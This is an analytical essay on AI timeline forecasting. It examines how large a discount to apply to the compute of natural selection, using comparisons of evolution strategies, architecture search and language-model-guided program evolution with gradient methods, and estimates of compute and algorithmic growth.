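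The evolution strategy came this close even though its estimated direction had a correlation of only 3.9 percent with the true gradient. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how many copies it would need to catch up, but runs with such large populations required too much computation, so they simulated them by adding noise to the true gradient. When they set the noise to give the same correlation as the real run, the simulated learning curve was almost identical to the real one.

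In the simulations, a correlation of 20 percent was enough to nearly match gradient search, with 98.99 percent accuracy against 99.11 percent after 40,000 updates. Reaching that correlation took about 274,000 copies. A gradient step takes about as much computation as running three copies, so an evolutionary step took roughly 91,000 times as much, or 5.0 orders of magnitude more.

Kaya and Hashemi's formula implies a correlation of √(N / (N + D)), where N is the number of changes tested and D is the number of parameters. If Zhang and colleagues tested each change together with its opposite, as Salimans and colleagues did, then 10,000 copies tested 5,000 changes and 274,000 copies tested 137,000. The formula then gives correlations of 3.9 and 20.0 percent, which match the measured values. This is good evidence that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters,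 at least for the accuracy of a single update.

The number of tests needed for a given level of performance is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with only 28,938 parameters, which still needed 50,000 copies per update to reach 99 percent accuracy. With 10,000 copies, it stalled at about 98.7 percent.

More recently, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. EGGROLL is a version of evolution strategies that tests huge populations quickly by giving each copy of the model a change with a very simple structure. They used it to train a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update. The model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, lower than the 3.58 of a model trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data.

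The largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) as the gradient run, a difference of 2.3 orders of magnitude. The comparison is uneven because the two models had different architectures and the evolved one performed better. A smaller population might have been enough to match the gradient-trained model's performance.

The difference in arithmetic, which the discount measures, is also larger than the difference in GPU-hours. The largest run used 16 sequences of text per update and put each one through at least 65,536 copies of the network. Backpropagation needs computation equivalent to three passes through the network per sequence. If the networks take similar amounts of computation to run, the ratio is at least 22,000, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Presumably the gap in GPU-hours is smaller because training such a small model by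 backpropagation on 16 sequences leaves most of a GPU idle, and because the evolved model uses 8-bit integers, which chips process quickly.

### Tasks where evolution keeps up

Gradient descent loses most of its advantage in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. A program can't backpropagate through an unknown game to find which joystick movement caused a win. So reinforcement learning methods, like evolutionary search, estimate their gradients from trials, usually by choosing actions partly at random and reinforcing those that came before a reward.

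Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 51 Atari games. The evolutionary runs used about three times as many frames of play (1 billion instead of 320 million) but about the same total computation, because they needed no backpropagation or second network to predict rewards. Evolution did better on 23 games and worse on 28, so the difference in compute efficiency was about zero orders of magnitude.

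One experiment compared evolution with TRPO, a gradient-based method, on six simulated robot-control tasks by counting the simulated time steps each needed. To match TRPO's final performance, evolution needed between 0.30 times as many steps, on a swimming task, and 7.88 times as many, on a walking task. This is a difference of −0.5 to 0.9 orders of magnitude, where a negative number means that evolution needed fewer steps.

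Salimans and colleagues attribute this to the length of the task. When a program explores by varying its actions, the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of steps. An evolution strategy varies the parameters once and then scores the whole attempt, however long it lasts. It therefore does relatively well when actions have much later effects that can't be predicted well.

Feedback in natural selection is extremely sparse, since an animal's life produces a single score at the end. Engineers who had to train a system in the same way, with feedback only after years of experience, could not count on gradient descent to reduce the computation by five orders of magnitude. Much of that saving comes from replacing the original task with one that has a correct answer at every step, such as predicting the next word of a text.

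Evolution strategies have also done well at fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned from text. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers adjusted all the parameters of seven models, which had between half a billion and eight billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies of the model per update. With the same number of attempts at training questions, evolution strategies scored higher on every model than two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The largest Qwen model's score rose from 31.2 percent to 66.8 percent with evolution strategies, compared with 55.1 percent for the better of the two reinforcement learning methods.

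In most cases evolution matched the performance of gradient search with less than 20 percent as many attempts, a reduction of more than 0.7 orders of magnitude. This result comes from a single kind of puzzle, so it may not hold for others. Sarkar and colleagues got a similar result with a different model. Given the same hardware and time, evolution reached 35 percent on Countdown and GRPO reached 23 percent, partly because evolution needed less memory per attempt and could run 1,024 attempts in parallel on one GPU, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, the two methods performed about equally well.

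Thirty copies of a model with billions of parameters should give an almost useless estimate of its gradient. Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that only a few combinations of parameters matter. If so, gradient descent probably did most of the optimization during earlier training. An experiment by Sarkar and colleagues supports this. When they trained a model from scratch, a population of two did far worse than a large one, although other researchers had fine-tuned models with populations that small.

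### Evolving the design of a network

Both methods discussed so far adjust the parameters of a fixed network. Neural architecture search instead looks for the network's design, and each candidate then learns from data. Its form is closer to that of natural evolution, which selected genomes that build brains able to learn.

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) evolved AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved image classifier to beat human designs. Their method favours younger candidates, so an old design can't keep dominating the population. They also found that evolution got results faster than reinforcement learning on the same hardware, especially early in the search.

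Researchers usually measure such a search in GPU-days, which *A Survey on Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search* (2020) defines as the number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) lists 3,150 GPU-days (450 GPUs for seven days) for AmoebaNet-A, which was designed by evolutionary search, and one GPU-day for DARTS, a difference of 3.5 orders of magnitude. DARTS mixes all the possible operations together, uses gradients to adjust how much each contributes, and keeps the strongest. AmoebaNet-A was slightly more accurate, with an error of 25.5 percent on the ImageNet image test against 26.9 percent for DARTS.

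Most of this reduction in compute comes from sharing parameters among candidate designs, so it doesn't measure the advantage of gradients over evolution. *Fine-Tuning DARTS for Image Classification* (2020) reports that the reinforcement-learning search that found NASNet took 2,000 GPU-days. A later method called ENAS also used reinforcement learning and took about half a GPU-day. *DEGAS* (2019) explains that ENAS's candidates share their parameters, so the program doesn't have to train each one from scratch. The same general type of search thus came to need about 4,000 times fewer GPU-days, a reduction of 3.6 orders of magnitude, without using gradients to choose the design.

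These experiments therefore mainly show that fitness can be evaluated with much less computation. One idea, sharing parameters between designs, reduced the computation by 3.6 orders of magnitude, which is encouraging for engineers. But it required a set of designs similar enough to share parameters, which a search that begins with primitive nervous systems might not have.

### Language models that propose the mutations

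Since at least 2022, researchers have also replaced random mutation with changes suggested by a language model. The model reads a program that already works fairly well, along with its score, and proposes a change. The system runs the new program and keeps it if it is useful. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is the best-known example.

Several of these systems have tried to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, reached 2.63598 after testing only 150 programs, and they write that earlier systems typically needed thousands. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000, they tested 1.1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude fewer programs.

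Some of ShinkaEvolve's methods resemble improvements to natural selection that Shulman and Bostrom proposed. ShinkaEvolve compares each proposed program with earlier ones and rejects near-copies before testing them, much as an engineer could avoid repeating lethal mutations. It also keeps notes on what has worked and more often uses the language models that have recently produced the biggest improvements.

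Other systems show how much the count depends on what one counts:

| System | Candidates or tests | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | "Thousands" of tests, by Lange and colleagues' description of earlier systems | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 tests | 2.63598 |
| Squeeze Evolve | Up to 6,400 candidates, with none run during the search | 2.63590 |

*Squeeze Evolve* (2026) describes a search with 128 candidates in each of 50 rounds. The search selected programs by how confident the language models were in them, without running them, and tested only a sample of 128 at the end. It needed about as many tests as ShinkaEvolve but may have generated 40 times as many programs. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lists a newer AlphaEvolve result that matches ShinkaEvolve's to five decimal places, so using fewer tests did not give ShinkaEvolve a lasting lead in quality.

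*CodeEvolve* (2025) isolates the effect of a better search. On the same problem, a simple evolutionary version needed more than twice as many tests as the full system to reach the same score. This difference, a little over 0.3 orders of magnitude, is much smaller than the total difference between ShinkaEvolve and earlier systems.

Evolutionary search can also produce programs that use gradients. ShinkaEvolve's best circle-packing program places the circles in a spiral, refines their positions with a gradient-based method, and adds random moves to escape local optima.

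### The ratios next to discounts of 6, 10 and 25

The table converts the main ratios into orders of magnitude. The last three columns give the part of each discount that the ratio would leave unexplained. Only the first five rows directly compare an evolutionary method with a gradient-based one on similar terms. The architecture figure combines the effect of using gradients with the effect of using tests that need less compute, and the circle-packing figure compares newer evolutionary searches with older ones.

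| Comparison | Unit | Saving | Missing from 6 | Missing from 10 | Missing from 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, predicted parity | Computation | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Small language model from scratch | GPU-hours | 2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Atari games | Computation | About 0 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Robot control | Simulated steps | −0.5 to 0.9 | 5.1 to 6.5 | 9.1 to 10.5 | 24.1 to 25.5 |
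| Fine-tuning on Countdown | Attempts at questions | Below −0.7 | Over 6.7 | Over 10.7 | Over 25.7 |
| AmoebaNet-A and DARTS | GPU-days | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 21.5 |
| Circle packing | Program tests | 1.1 to 1.8 | 4.2 to 4.9 | 8.2 to 8.9 | 23.2 to 23.9 |

A discount of six orders of magnitude is only slightly larger than the highest measured saving in the table. A discount of ten orders of magnitude is well above that saving, and a discount of 25 is far above it.

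These networks are tiny compared with a brain, and the gap in computation between evolutionary and gradient search should grow with size. On the digits task, evolutionary search needed about one altered copy for every 12 parameters to match gradient search. Each gradient step takes as much computation as three copies, so the ratio of evolutionary to gradient computation is about D/36, where D is the number of parameters. If that fraction held for larger problems in which every parameter mattered, the ratio would be 2 × 10^7, or 7.3 orders of magnitude, for a search over 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, Cotra's figure for the human genome. It would be 13.4 orders of magnitude for a search over 10^15 parameters, the most synapses that her figures imply for a human brain.

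On the same assumption, a saving of 10 orders of magnitude requires 3.6 × 10^11 parameters that matter, and a saving of 25 orders of magnitude requires 3.6 × 10^26, which is hundreds of billions of times the number of synapses in a brain. The advantage of gradients over scores therefore can't justify a discount of 25 orders of magnitude, even on an extrapolation that favours one. The extrapolation is also unreliable, because the fine-tuning experiments adjusted billions of parameters with 30 copies, and a rule of one copy per 12 parameters would have required hundreds of millions.

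### Natural selection was not in the experiments

Researchers engineered the evolutionary methods in these comparisons, choosing the networks, the size of the mutations and a score that measured only the skill they wanted. Salimans and colleagues found that random changes often produced players that repeated a single action whatever happened in the game, which made their method unreliable until they changed how some of the networks processed their inputs.

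Evolution strategies also use the results from every copy, including the bad ones, and combine thousands of copies into one new parent. Zhang and colleagues point out that nothing in nature mates hundreds or thousands of individuals at once. The methods are still improving. An earlier version tested each random change twice, while Kaya and Hashemi's version tests it once and compares each copy with the average of the others. With equal time in 14 fine-tuning comparisons, the newer version was significantly better in 11 and significantly worse in none.

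For these reasons, natural selection was probably less efficient than the evolutionary methods that gradient descent outperformed on the digits task. Any efficiency gained from clearer tests and a single goal would then add to the measured 5.0 orders of magnitude, and the total could easily reach six. However, the digits experiment evolved every connection directly, whereas natural selection evolved genomes for brains that adjust their own connections during life. Natural selection therefore didn't have to discover everything an adult brain knows by trial and error, so the experiment may overstate natural selection's disadvantage.

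The recent results with language models are also limited as evidence about the discount, because the models that proposed programs for ShinkaEvolve had already learned from human text, including much code and mathematics. They therefore rarely needed to try changes that a programmer would recognise as pointless. ShinkaEvolve's count of 150 tests excludes the computation used to train those models. The circle-packing problem is also small, with only 78 unknowns (two coordinates and a radius for each of 26 circles).

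Whether that training should count depends on what the discount is supposed to measure. If engineers must start where the first nervous systems started, neither the fine-tuning results nor the circle-packing results apply, because both start from models that already contain much human knowledge. If engineers may use human text, the computation they need depends mainly on what it takes to train the language model, and little on how much computation evolution performed.

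## How far timelines move when the discount changes

Since nobody has measured the discount, it matters how much of a forecast depends on it. Suppose a forecaster treats the discounted evolution total as the training requirement and asks when someone will meet it. The answer depends on the growth of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If it grows at a constant rate:

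date = t₀ + (log10 E − d − log10 C₀) ÷ (h + g)

Here E is the evolution total, d is the discount, and C₀ is the effective compute of the largest training run in year t₀. Each year, larger physical computation adds h orders of magnitude to effective compute and algorithmic progress adds g. Changing the discount changes only d, so:

years moved = change in discount ÷ (h + g)

The evolution total and the starting point don't affect how far a change in the discount moves the date. Two forecasters whose totals are ten orders of magnitude apart will agree on how far an extra order of magnitude of discount moves the date, even though they disagree about the date itself.

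Shulman and Bostrom's example discounts, 5 and 25 orders of magnitude, differ by 20 orders of magnitude. At the hardware growth they assumed in 2012, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, making up that difference would take 134 years. Scott Alexander's 2026 post for Astral Codex Ten gives two faster rates, both for effective compute. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that Epoch AI's data show it growing 10.7-fold a year.

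| Yearly growth | Years per order of magnitude | Shift for a change of 6 | Shift for a change of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware in 2012) | 6.7 | 40 years | 134 years |
| 3.6-fold (Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander) | 1.8 | 11 years | 36 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data, according to Alexander) | 0.97 | 6 years | 19 years |

The 2012 rate is so much slower because it covers only hardware. The other two also include bigger budgets and better algorithms.

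The 3.6 figure is uncertain. Alexander's post cites the same number as Epoch's figure for the growth of physical computation alone, and multiplying it by threefold algorithmic progress gives roughly the 10.7. The original settings of Davidson's online model had effective compute growing only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the 20 orders of magnitude would equal 50 years of growth.

Effective compute could also grow faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20 percent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029. Tripling the current rate of about one order of magnitude a year would cut the 19 years to six and a half.

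### Why nobody can extend these lines for decades

The rule works well for a change of one or two orders of magnitude. Over 20, it assumes growth that the world can't supply.

At the 10.7-fold rate, about half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from physical computation. Sustaining that rate for 19 years would require the physical computation used in the largest training run to grow by nearly 11 orders of magnitude. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, so a run that much larger would need around 3 × 10^37 FLOP.

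Money would run out long before that. The largest known AI data center has cost about $35 billion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts all capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If the cost of the largest data center grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly as fast as spending on training has grown recently, it would exceed the world's annual output in about nine years. Power is a similar problem. The largest data center has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, so one a thousand times as fast, with equally efficient chips, would need the output of about a thousand large nuclear reactors.

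Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. This source of growth is easy to exhaust. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, which would make runs roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030. In a 2025 update of Davidson's model, energy becomes a serious constraint at about 10^29 FLOP, chip production and data at about 10^30, and communication within data centers at about 10^31. These thresholds are between two and four and a half orders of magnitude above Grok 4's training compute.

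Changing the discount by an order of magnitude moves the forecast date by more years once growth in effective compute slows. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until 2030, then by a fifth of an order a year, and that a forecaster's discount implies the requirement will be met in 2030. If the discount should be two orders larger, the date moves two years earlier, to 2028. If it should be two orders smaller, the date moves ten years later, to 2040.

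Automated research could have the opposite effect. In the updated Davidson model, effective compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation of the economy, so even a very large error in a compute requirement met during that period would hardly change the date. But this applies only to systems that come after the acceleration starts, because the AI that starts it has to be trained while compute is still growing at the ordinary pace.

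### The distance from today's training runs

As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed or developers have not published enough for outsiders to estimate their larger runs. A run ten times the size of Grok 4 would reduce every gap in the next table by one order of magnitude.

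Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to credit Grok 4 with five years of algorithmic progress. Progress of threefold a year multiplies its computation by 243, to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, and progress of tenfold a year raises it to 5 × 10^31. The table applies various discounts to Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP and shows how many orders of magnitude Grok 4 still falls short. A negative number means that Grok 4 used more than the discounted requirement.

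| Discount | Requirement (FLOP) | Gap with no algorithmic progress | Gap at 3-fold progress a year | Gap at 10-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^41 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 10^36 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 10^31 | 4.3 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| 15 | 10^26 | −0.7 | −3.1 | −5.7 |

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, including threefold algorithmic progress, the requirement could be met in 2027 with a discount of 10 orders of magnitude, in 2032 with a discount of 5, and in 2037 with no discount. The 2037 date isn't believable, because it would require a physical training run of about 10^33 FLOP, 100 times the highest of the limits above.

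A discount of 15 looks too large, at least for current methods. Grok 4 used five times the computation that this discount implies would be enough, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and it has not had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. A discount of 15 could still be right for a very different method that nobody has tried at that scale.

The calculation also runs backwards. If someone trains transformative AI in year t with C FLOP, the implied discount for 2020 methods is:

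d = 41 − log10 C − g × (t − 2020)

Davidson's original model put the requirement at 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which implies a discount of about 4 at threefold progress. The 2025 update lowered the requirement to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which implies a discount of about 7.7. Neither requirement was derived from evolution. The lower one combines a guess that 2024 AI systems could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks with Davidson's estimate of how much more computation full automation would take.

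The implied discount depends as much on the rate of algorithmic progress as on the size of the training run. A 10^29 FLOP run that succeeded in 2030 would imply a discount of about 7 orders of magnitude if algorithms improved threefold a year, but only 2 if they improved tenfold.

### Why a language model doesn't measure the discount

Even a successful training run would give an incomplete answer, because language models learn from human writing. By Cotra's figures, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP before adulthood. If a hundred million people wrote the text that a model learns from, their brains performed about 10^32 FLOP before adulthood, 200,000 times the computation used to train Grok 4. Most of that went into things other than writing, so it would be wrong to add all of it to the model's training computation. But the figure for training computation includes none of it, and none of the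 computation evolution performed to produce the writers.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that they should model data as a third term alongside computation and algorithms. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds the argument persuasive and notes that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and spend billions of dollars on data.

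Some of that improvement also depends on computation that isn't counted. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training computation, a saving of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. That figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher, though the saving depends on having one. A forecaster who subtracts data-driven gains like these from the evolution total is comparing evolution, which had to search from nothing, with a method that copies an existing answer.

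### How fast algorithms improve

The conversions above depend heavily on g, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. The standard figure, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, is a threefold reduction each year in the computation needed for a given performance. It covers the main phase of training on text, from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a twofold to sixfold reduction, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

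Part of the difficulty is that tests become obsolete. A test that separates the models of 2020 from each other is too easy for those of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale:

score = σ(α × (model's capability − test's difficulty))

The function σ turns the difference into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α describes how quickly scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Many models took several of the same tests, so the researchers could compare even models that had no test in common. They then checked how much computation it took to reach the same capability in different years. Their main method gave sixfold progress a year, and two alternatives gave tenfold and twentyfold.

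*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate and uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation. The median across levels is a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The post's overall forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

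This measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, which they can do partly by distilling a stronger model. Whoever trains the first transformative model will have no stronger model to distill, so catch-up rates probably overstate the progress that affects when that model arrives.

Earlier work estimated the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions the gains came from. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced, but the actual advantage was 7.9-fold. Adding up natural selection's separate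 inefficiencies leads to the same kind of overestimate.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. Transformers make better use of extra computation than LSTMs do, so their advantage grows with the size of the training run. In Epoch AI's summary of the experiments, the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the part that doesn't depend on scale at 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9 percent a year.

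The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion extrapolates to runs a million times larger. If the extrapolation is right, h and g are not independent. Between the two measured points, each order of magnitude of computation added about 0.4 orders of magnitude to the advantage over LSTMs. Physical computation growing 3.6-fold a year would then produce about 1.7-fold yearly "algorithmic progress" without any new inventions, and that progress would stop when the spending stopped.

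Gains over LSTMs shouldn't count as progress on Cotra's requirement, because the leading language models were already transformers by 2020. A direct comparison with 2020 is more useful. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Epoch AI estimates two- to fivefold progress a year. That is 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude over five years, and the threefold annual figure used for Grok 4 gives 2.4, near the middle of that range.

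Ho's best guess, which includes later phases of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He says this guess might change depending on the day. The next table combines several estimates with fivefold growth in physical computation.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Years per order of magnitude | Shift for a change of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as annualized by Epoch AI | 2.2-fold | 0.95 | 19 years |
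| The 2024 paper by Ho and others | 3-fold | 0.85 | 17 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 0.68 | 14 years |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 0.59 | 12 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20-fold | 0.50 | 10 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.40 | 8 years |

These rates apply only as long as the growth lasts. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses tenfold growth for hardware, spending and algorithms combined, and calls that conservative. That rate is close to the one in the top row.

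### Ten percent of a forecast

These shifts apply to someone who relies on the evolution anchor alone. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of 10 percent, and a weighted mixture like hers shifts much less when the discount changes.

Let w again be the anchor's weight and F(x) its probability that x FLOP is enough, now with any discount included. R(x) is the same probability under everything else in the forecast. The overall median, m, is the point where:

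w × F(m) + (1 − w) × R(m) = 0.5

However large or small the discount, F(m) can't go below 0 or above 1. Putting in those two values gives the limits for R(m):

(0.5 − w) ÷ (1 − w) ≤ R(m) ≤ 0.5 ÷ (1 − w)

With a weight of 10 percent, the overall median always lies between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the rest of the forecast, even with a discount of 25 or a surcharge of 19.

| Weight of the evolution anchor | Lowest possible median, as a percentile of the rest | Highest possible median |
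|---|---|---|
| 3% (Hobbhahn) | 48th | 52nd |
| 10% (Cotra) | 44th | 56th |
| 42% | 14th | 86th |
| 57% | No limit | No limit |

Cotra's remarks about reasonable disagreement would allow the last two weights. If the anchor's weight is above 50 percent, the anchor can put the median anywhere.

The number of years between the 44th and 56th percentiles depends on how spread out the rest of the forecast is. Suppose the rest follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, centred on 10^34.5 FLOP with a standard deviation of five, and the evolution anchor has the same standard deviation. The two percentiles are then only 1.4 orders of magnitude apart. A discount of six orders of magnitude lowers the anchor from 10^41 to 10^35 FLOP but lowers the overall median by only half an order of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that makes the median date less than a year earlier, compared with 11 years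 earlier for someone who uses the anchor alone.

A component's weight similarly limits how much it can change the probability of transformative AI by a given date. A component with a weight of 10 percent can change that probability by at most ten percentage points, and one with a weight of 3 percent by at most three.

### Where the discount matters more

Some people use evolution to support a claim about the chance of transformative AI this century instead of a median date. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, gave transformative AI at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His argument for 2060 rests mostly on very large training runs for brain-sized models. His argument for 2100 uses evolution, drawing on Cotra's projection that by then someone could afford as many computations as all animals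 in history performed. He would have trouble understanding anyone who put the chance by 2100 below a third.

A discount only makes this argument safer, since the computation would become affordable sooner, but a surcharge could undermine it. If the undiscounted total became affordable in 2100 and growth by then had fallen back to the hardware pace of 2012, raising the total by six orders of magnitude would move the date to 2140, and lowering it by six would move it to 2060. Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who extrapolate to the anchor in this way, an environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate might add decades or even centuries. Still, Karnofsky bases his two thirds partly on 80 more years of new algorithms, investment and data, not on evolution alone.

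Sempere thought the anchor mattered more than its official weight implied, because it was a particularly forceful "outside view" that could persuade people who distrusted detailed predictions about AI. When he argued that the total was too low, he suggested that readers change their beliefs by 0.1 percent if they track their timelines in a spreadsheet and don't much care about the anchor, and by up to 10 percent if they would move all of Cotra's weight on it to much longer timelines. The upper figure matches the ten-point limit for a mixture. He added that anyone who relied on the anchor more heavily could update much more.

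The discount matters most to a forecaster who spreads probability evenly below a ceiling. If the ceiling is 20 orders of magnitude away, each order gets 5 percent, and if it is 40 away, each gets 2.5 percent. Christiano, who argued for this approach, thought that with a ceiling 20 orders away and no other information, a 20 percent chance for the next four orders was a reasonable first estimate.

With threefold algorithmic progress and no discount, the gap between Grok 4 and the ceiling is 11.9 orders of magnitude, and there is a 34 percent chance that the next four will be enough. A discount of five orders of magnitude narrows the gap to 6.9 and raises the chance to 58 percent. The median date moves only half as much as the ceiling because it lies halfway across the gap. At 10.7-fold growth a year, this discount brings the ceiling forward by nearly five years and the median by about two and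 a half.

A commenter objected to Christiano that the ceiling applies to a rerun of evolution, while the probability below it comes mostly from neural networks. Networks might stop improving as they get bigger and never reach human intelligence, with 10^41 FLOP or any other amount. I think this is a fair objection to treating the ceiling as certain, but the even spread is still a rough starting point for someone who believes researchers will keep looking for better methods.

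### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

Cotra's median fell in the early 2050s, and her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. To explain the gap, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which compared its assumptions with Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation. They ignored the trend towards longer training runs, but their larger error was to expect algorithmic progress of about 30 percent a year, when it was 200 percent in Epoch's data. On Alexander's figures, this larger error accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

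Cotra had chosen a slower rate than the 16-month halving in her main source, the study of image classifiers. She reasoned that researchers could work more directly on a narrow test than on transformative AI, and that transformative AI might need progress on several separate problems. This adjustment explains only about a third of her error, because even the unadjusted rate comes to about 1.7-fold a year, well short of threefold.

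Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, because image classification was easy by then and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. But *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a later estimate for the same kind of task, in which the computation needed halves every nine months, or 2.5-fold progress a year. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from 4 to 25 months, so Cotra's source may also have had too little data.

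The error in the growth rate had a much larger effect than any plausible change to the evolution anchor. Alexander estimates that the forecast had to cross about 12 orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra would have had to lower the whole requirement by 5.5 orders of magnitude to bring the date forward by the same ten years at the slower rate. Discounting the evolution anchor alone by six orders lowers the median requirement by only about half an order. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with feedback after hours or days hardly changes the result. He isn't sure whether this shows that the method worked or that Cotra was lucky.

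The lower compute requirement may explain more of the shift to earlier dates than Alexander suggests. He reports that Crox got a date of 2030 when he reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers, but the 2025 update changed both the growth rates and the requirement. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, with the old growth rates, moved it to 2032. Together, the changes gave a central date of late 2028 and an average of 2030 across scenarios. The lower requirement had the larger effect, though it had nothing to do with natural selection.

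Researchers can check growth forecasts against five years of data, but they can't yet tell how far off the anchors were because nobody has trained transformative AI. Cotra's forecast looks late mostly in comparison with other forecasts. Epoch AI agrees that she underestimated algorithmic progress, but it cites Alexander for this, so its agreement isn't independent confirmation.

In 2022, Hobbhahn complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in computing prices as fixed numbers rather than uncertain ones. If physical computation grows fivefold a year, Ho's 80 percent interval for algorithmic progress implies that crossing 12 orders of magnitude could take anywhere from 5 to 12 years, even with the discount unchanged.
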